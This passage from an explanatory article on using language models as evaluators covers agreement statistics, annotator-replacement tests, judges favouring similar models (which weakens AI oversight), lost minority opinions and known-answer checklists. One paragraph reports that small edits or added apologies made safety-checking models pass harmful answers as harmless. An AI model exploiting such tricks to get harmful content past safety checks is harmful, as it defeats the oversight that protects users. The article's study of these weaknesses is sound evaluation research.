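| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |

On MT-Bench, every evaluator's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. Chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, can't explain the whole gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If three verdicts were equally likely, two raters would agree a third of the time by chance, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the reported 0.48.

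The rest of the gap seems to come from ties. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. By the same rough calculation, the 63% agreement between two people gives a kappa of about 0.45, which about half of the 21 evaluators reached. So the kappas are low mostly because it is hard to agree on MT-Bench, for people as well as models.

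The evaluators' rankings varied a lot between the three tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 19th or 20th on JudgeBench (the paper gives both). Some movement is unsurprising because neighbouring kappas on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart on average. But Llama's kappa of 0.283 on JudgeBench is poor regardless of rank. It was far better at predicting which answer people would like than at identifying which was correct.

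An evaluator can be reliable without being valid. One that always chose the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. In the audit, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable evaluator, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 between repeated runs on MT-Bench, but it also had the largest position bias and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a team should replace its annotators with a model. A kappa of 0.5 or an agreement of 85% doesn't settle that question. The procedure requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

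The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator better matches the others. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label 100 replies. With Ana left out, the test counts how many of Ben's and Cleo's labels match the model's on each reply, and how many match Ana's. Say the model has more matches on 15 replies, Ana has more on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good as Ana on 80% of replies and Ana is at least as good as the model on 85%.

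If *f* is the model's share and *h* is Ana's, the model beats Ana when the data give significant evidence that

$$f > h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the fact that the model is cheaper. To check for significance, the program calculates

$$t = \frac{(h - f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of replies and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference for each reply (1 if Ana did better, −1 if the model did, and 0 if they were equal). Here *s* is about 0.59. With a margin of 0.2, *t* is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.059, or about −2.5. A value this low would occur less than 1% of the time if the model were really 20 points behind, so the model beats Ana, even though Ana did better on more replies. With a margin of 0.1, *t* is only about −0.8 and the model doesn't beat her.

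The program repeats this for Ben and Cleo and corrects for the higher risk of a false win when running several tests. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of annotators it beats, is at least 0.5. With three annotators, it has to beat at least two.

Calderon and colleagues recommend margins of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This makes experts the easiest to replace, which is justified if they differ from other annotators only in cost. But mistakes may also matter more in work that requires experts, and the researchers say that any margin needs a justification. The choice of margin largely determines whether a model passes. When the researchers tried different margins for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and nearly every one failed below 0.05.

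With the recommended margins and no examples in the prompt, most of the six models tested passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. With four examples added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval. At least one model passed with some version of the prompt on each of the ten datasets except MT-Bench.

That exception doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues, because failing the test doesn't prove that a model is worse than people. The MT-Bench sample had only 120 comparisons with about two human verdicts each, so "the others" usually meant one person, and a match would have been hard to show even if it existed.

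The results also differed within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed the test for colour but did poorly on shape. When they rated emotional support for queer teenagers, they all passed for sensitivity and all failed for four of the other nine qualities. A team therefore needs to run the test separately for each criterion.

A model can also pass without distinguishing good texts from bad. On SummEval, the small model Mistral 7B had the best average result against the annotators, although its scores correlated only 0.12 with theirs. The annotators had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. It matched them on most summaries, but its scores would be useless for finding the inconsistent ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases.

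### A newer version of the test

The original test needs to know who gave each rating and works poorly if each annotator rates only a few items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version without this requirement. A program draws three human ratings per item, replaces one of them with the model's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. If $R_h$ is the alpha for three people and $R_m$ the alpha for two people and the model, the model passes if there is significant evidence that

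$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

If the people's alpha is 0.60, for example, replacing one of them with the model must not lower it by more than 0.04. The program repeats the comparison on many random draws of items and ratings, and the model has to stay within the margin in at least 95% of those draws.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including some with images, audio or video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each case, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably a little too high, because each model had several attempts on the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

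The task affected the results more than the choice of model did. Every model passed the test for restaurant reviews, but none passed it for a dataset about loneliness. People agreed almost perfectly on that dataset (an alpha of 0.90), and substituting even the best model lowered alpha to 0.61.

One dataset, a set of labelled photographs, has known answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks out accurate models. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. These results strongly support the test for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong.

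However, the test means little when the human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that gave random labels started to pass once the human raters' alpha fell below 0.1, because replacing one near-random rater with another changes nothing. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, a level that most of their datasets on preferences between computer-generated images, recordings and similar material did not reach.

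### Favouring similar models

Random mistakes largely cancel out when a researcher averages over many texts, but a tendency to favour one kind of writer remains and can change which system wins, as Model A's mistakes did.

In the G-Eval paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 favoured text by language models. They had it score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5 that human annotators had already compared. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher scores on average, even in the group where the annotators had preferred the human summary.

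This may be a bias, but the evidence is weak. The averages all lay between 3.75 and 4, so the gaps were small. Agreement among the annotators was also close to chance, with an alpha of only 0.07. If their preferences were mostly noise, the group in which people preferred the human summary was close to a random selection, and GPT-4 was not contradicting a settled human judgment. Liu and colleagues also mention the annotators' low agreement and the possibility that a model applies the same standards when it writes and when it rates.

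Zheng and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They concluded that they had too little data to tell whether models prefer their own answers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of a broader problem. In the study, nine models judged whether 39 models' answers to difficult questions were correct, without an answer key. All the models also answered a multiple-choice version of the questions, which showed how accurate each model was and how similar its answers were to each judge's. The similarity score was a measure related to kappa that removes the overlap expected from accuracy alone.

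Judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because better models were also more similar to the better judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B ranked two models in the wrong order. It accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, but on the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

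Without an answer key, a judge relies on its own idea of the answer, so it will probably accept a mistake it would have made itself. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise its own style. Excluding a judge's own answers from a leaderboard therefore isn't enough, because models from other developers can share its mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. However, all nine judges were open models from 2024. Giving the judge an answer key should also remove much of the problem.

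Training can also make a chatbot more like its judge. Chehbouni and colleagues describe research on "preference leakage", in which a chatbot trained on text from one model gets inflated scores from a judge closely related to that model. A team that uses the same family of models to write its training data and to rate the results should therefore have people check at least some of the comparisons.

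### Lost disagreement

Most methods for comparing models with people treat the majority label or average score as the target. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority label gets a perfect result on their measure for comparing evaluators, even though its labels would never reflect the minority's opinion.

Matching the majority's judgment is enough for many tasks, such as deciding which of two chatbots to launch. But Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers have also proposed using language models to label hate speech and political affiliation, where disagreement between people can be informative. Suppose seven of ten people find a comment harmless, and the three who find it offensive belong to the group it is about. A model that labels the comment harmless agrees with most people, but its label doesn't show that members of that group were offended,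 which a moderator needs to know.

Omar and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a large and a small group of annotators had different views. A model that followed the large group usually passed their test, while one that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated. A pass therefore shows that a model fits the annotators as a whole, but the model may still misrepresent some of them.

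In 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed with the default prompt, replacing a person with the model raised agreement. On a set of moral judgments, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. This helps researchers who want one verdict per case, but those studying how divided people are would underestimate the division. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues propose running the test within each group, or failing any model that raises agreement by more than the margin.

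Models can also miss even the views that people share. In a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, agreement among the human raters was low (alpha = 0.20), and ten of the 11 models tested lowered it further. The weakness that Bavaresco and colleagues found in 2024 evidently persists.

Asking one model the same question many times doesn't recover the lost opinions. If it answers "offensive" three times out of ten, that split may happen to match the split among people, but it comes from random sampling and doesn't show which people would object or why.

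Some disagreement, though, is just noise from raters who rush or contradict themselves, as in the study by Karpinska and colleagues, and a model has no reason to reproduce it. A researcher can identify this noise by asking the same people again after a few weeks. People who hold a minority opinion will mostly repeat their answers, unlike careless raters.

### When the human ratings are unsound

All the comparisons with annotators assume that human ratings measure the right thing. Chehbouni and colleagues question this assumption. They use measurement theory from the social sciences, in which random errors make a measurement unreliable and systematic errors make it invalid.

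Early papers on LLM evaluators relied mostly on convergent validity, which means that a new measure correlates with one researchers already trust. A new thermometer that agrees with an accurate one is probably accurate too, but if the old one always reads two degrees too high, close agreement means the new one does as well.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human ratings of text are often a poor measure of its quality. Researchers define criteria inconsistently or not at all, and annotators may understand a question differently from the people who wrote it. Suppose a researcher asks annotators to rate how much of an article a summary covers, and the annotators give higher scores to summaries that sound confident. A model with the same weakness would agree closely with the annotators even though both were wrong about coverage. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their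 own study.

Other factors may also inflate the measured agreement between a model and people. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which uncertainty in the human labels inflated the correlation between an evaluator and people. Popular test sets such as SummEval and MT-Bench are public, so a model may have seen the human ratings in training. Nobody has measured how much such exposure matters for LLM evaluators, but it is another reason for a team to collect fresh ratings on its own texts.

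Even a model that really agrees with people on ordinary texts may not agree with them on texts written to fool it. Chehbouni and colleagues describe one experiment in which small changes to harmful answers led safety-checking models to classify up to 100% of them as harmless, and another in which adding an apology could have the same effect. Human annotators would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a high agreement rate on ordinary texts would have been a poor guide to how these models behave under attack.

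The critique is persuasive about what agreement can prove, but it doesn't show how often human ratings are invalid, which probably varies a great deal between tasks. It also applies just as much to human evaluation. If annotators misunderstand what coverage means, hiring more of them won't help, and a model that makes the same mistake costs less. The critique is therefore a reason to distrust a high agreement figure, but a much weaker reason to go back to human annotators.

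Better documentation would solve part of the problem. If researchers publish their definitions, instructions and individual ratings, others can see what the annotators judged and how much they agreed before comparing a model with them. For model raters, Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa or alpha alongside raw agreement, swapping the order of answers, and running each judgment at least three times. They also recommend using at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

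### Tests with known answers

Another reply to the critique is to stop treating people as the standard wherever something better exists. JudgeBench does this with pairs of answers, and Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, did it with a checklist. Zhu built each of 210 short answers to science questions from a random selection of the ten facts on its checklist, often replacing a missing fact with a similar-sounding sentence on the same subject. The correct verdict for every checklist item was therefore known from the start.

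Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each checklist fact as present or absent. In the 180 answers for which it gave usable verdicts, 4.72% of its marks were wrong. Almost all of the mistakes were missing facts marked as present. It made this mistake on 10.4% of the missing facts, and it marked only 0.1% of the present facts as absent. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 mistakes, so a team would know which lines to rewrite. A comparison with annotators could have established these error rates only by assuming that the annotators were right.

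Zhu used the same data to show how a reliability figure can mislead. A common measure for checklists, KR-20, shows how consistently the different lines rank the answers. A standardised version of it is

$$\frac{K\bar{\rho}}{1 + (K-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where *K* is the number of lines and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between them. Here *K* is 10 and $\bar{\rho}$ is 0.098, which gives 0.52. The usual version of the measure gave 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect evaluator would therefore have looked no more reliable than Claude, and both would have looked mediocre.

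The low figure comes mainly from how Zhu built the answers. If every answer contains about half of the facts, chosen at random, the lines have little in common and KR-20 is low, however accurate the evaluator is. In simulations with Claude's error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu acknowledges that the close match between Claude and the correct verdicts was partly luck, and the experiment used only one model. But the warning applies generally, because the formula does not separate the effect of the evaluator from that of the texts.

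Only some criteria have known answers. A researcher can write a summary that omits exactly two facts, but not a joke that is exactly 4 out of 5 for enjoyment. Enjoyment depends on how people react, so people have to be the standard for it, and it is difficult to choose which people to ask.

Sometimes a team can observe what people do instead of asking them for a rating. A library that wants clear instructions for renewing a card could send different versions to different groups of users and count how many people in each group bring the right documents. It could then check whether the model's clarity scores predict those counts better than the annotators' scores do.
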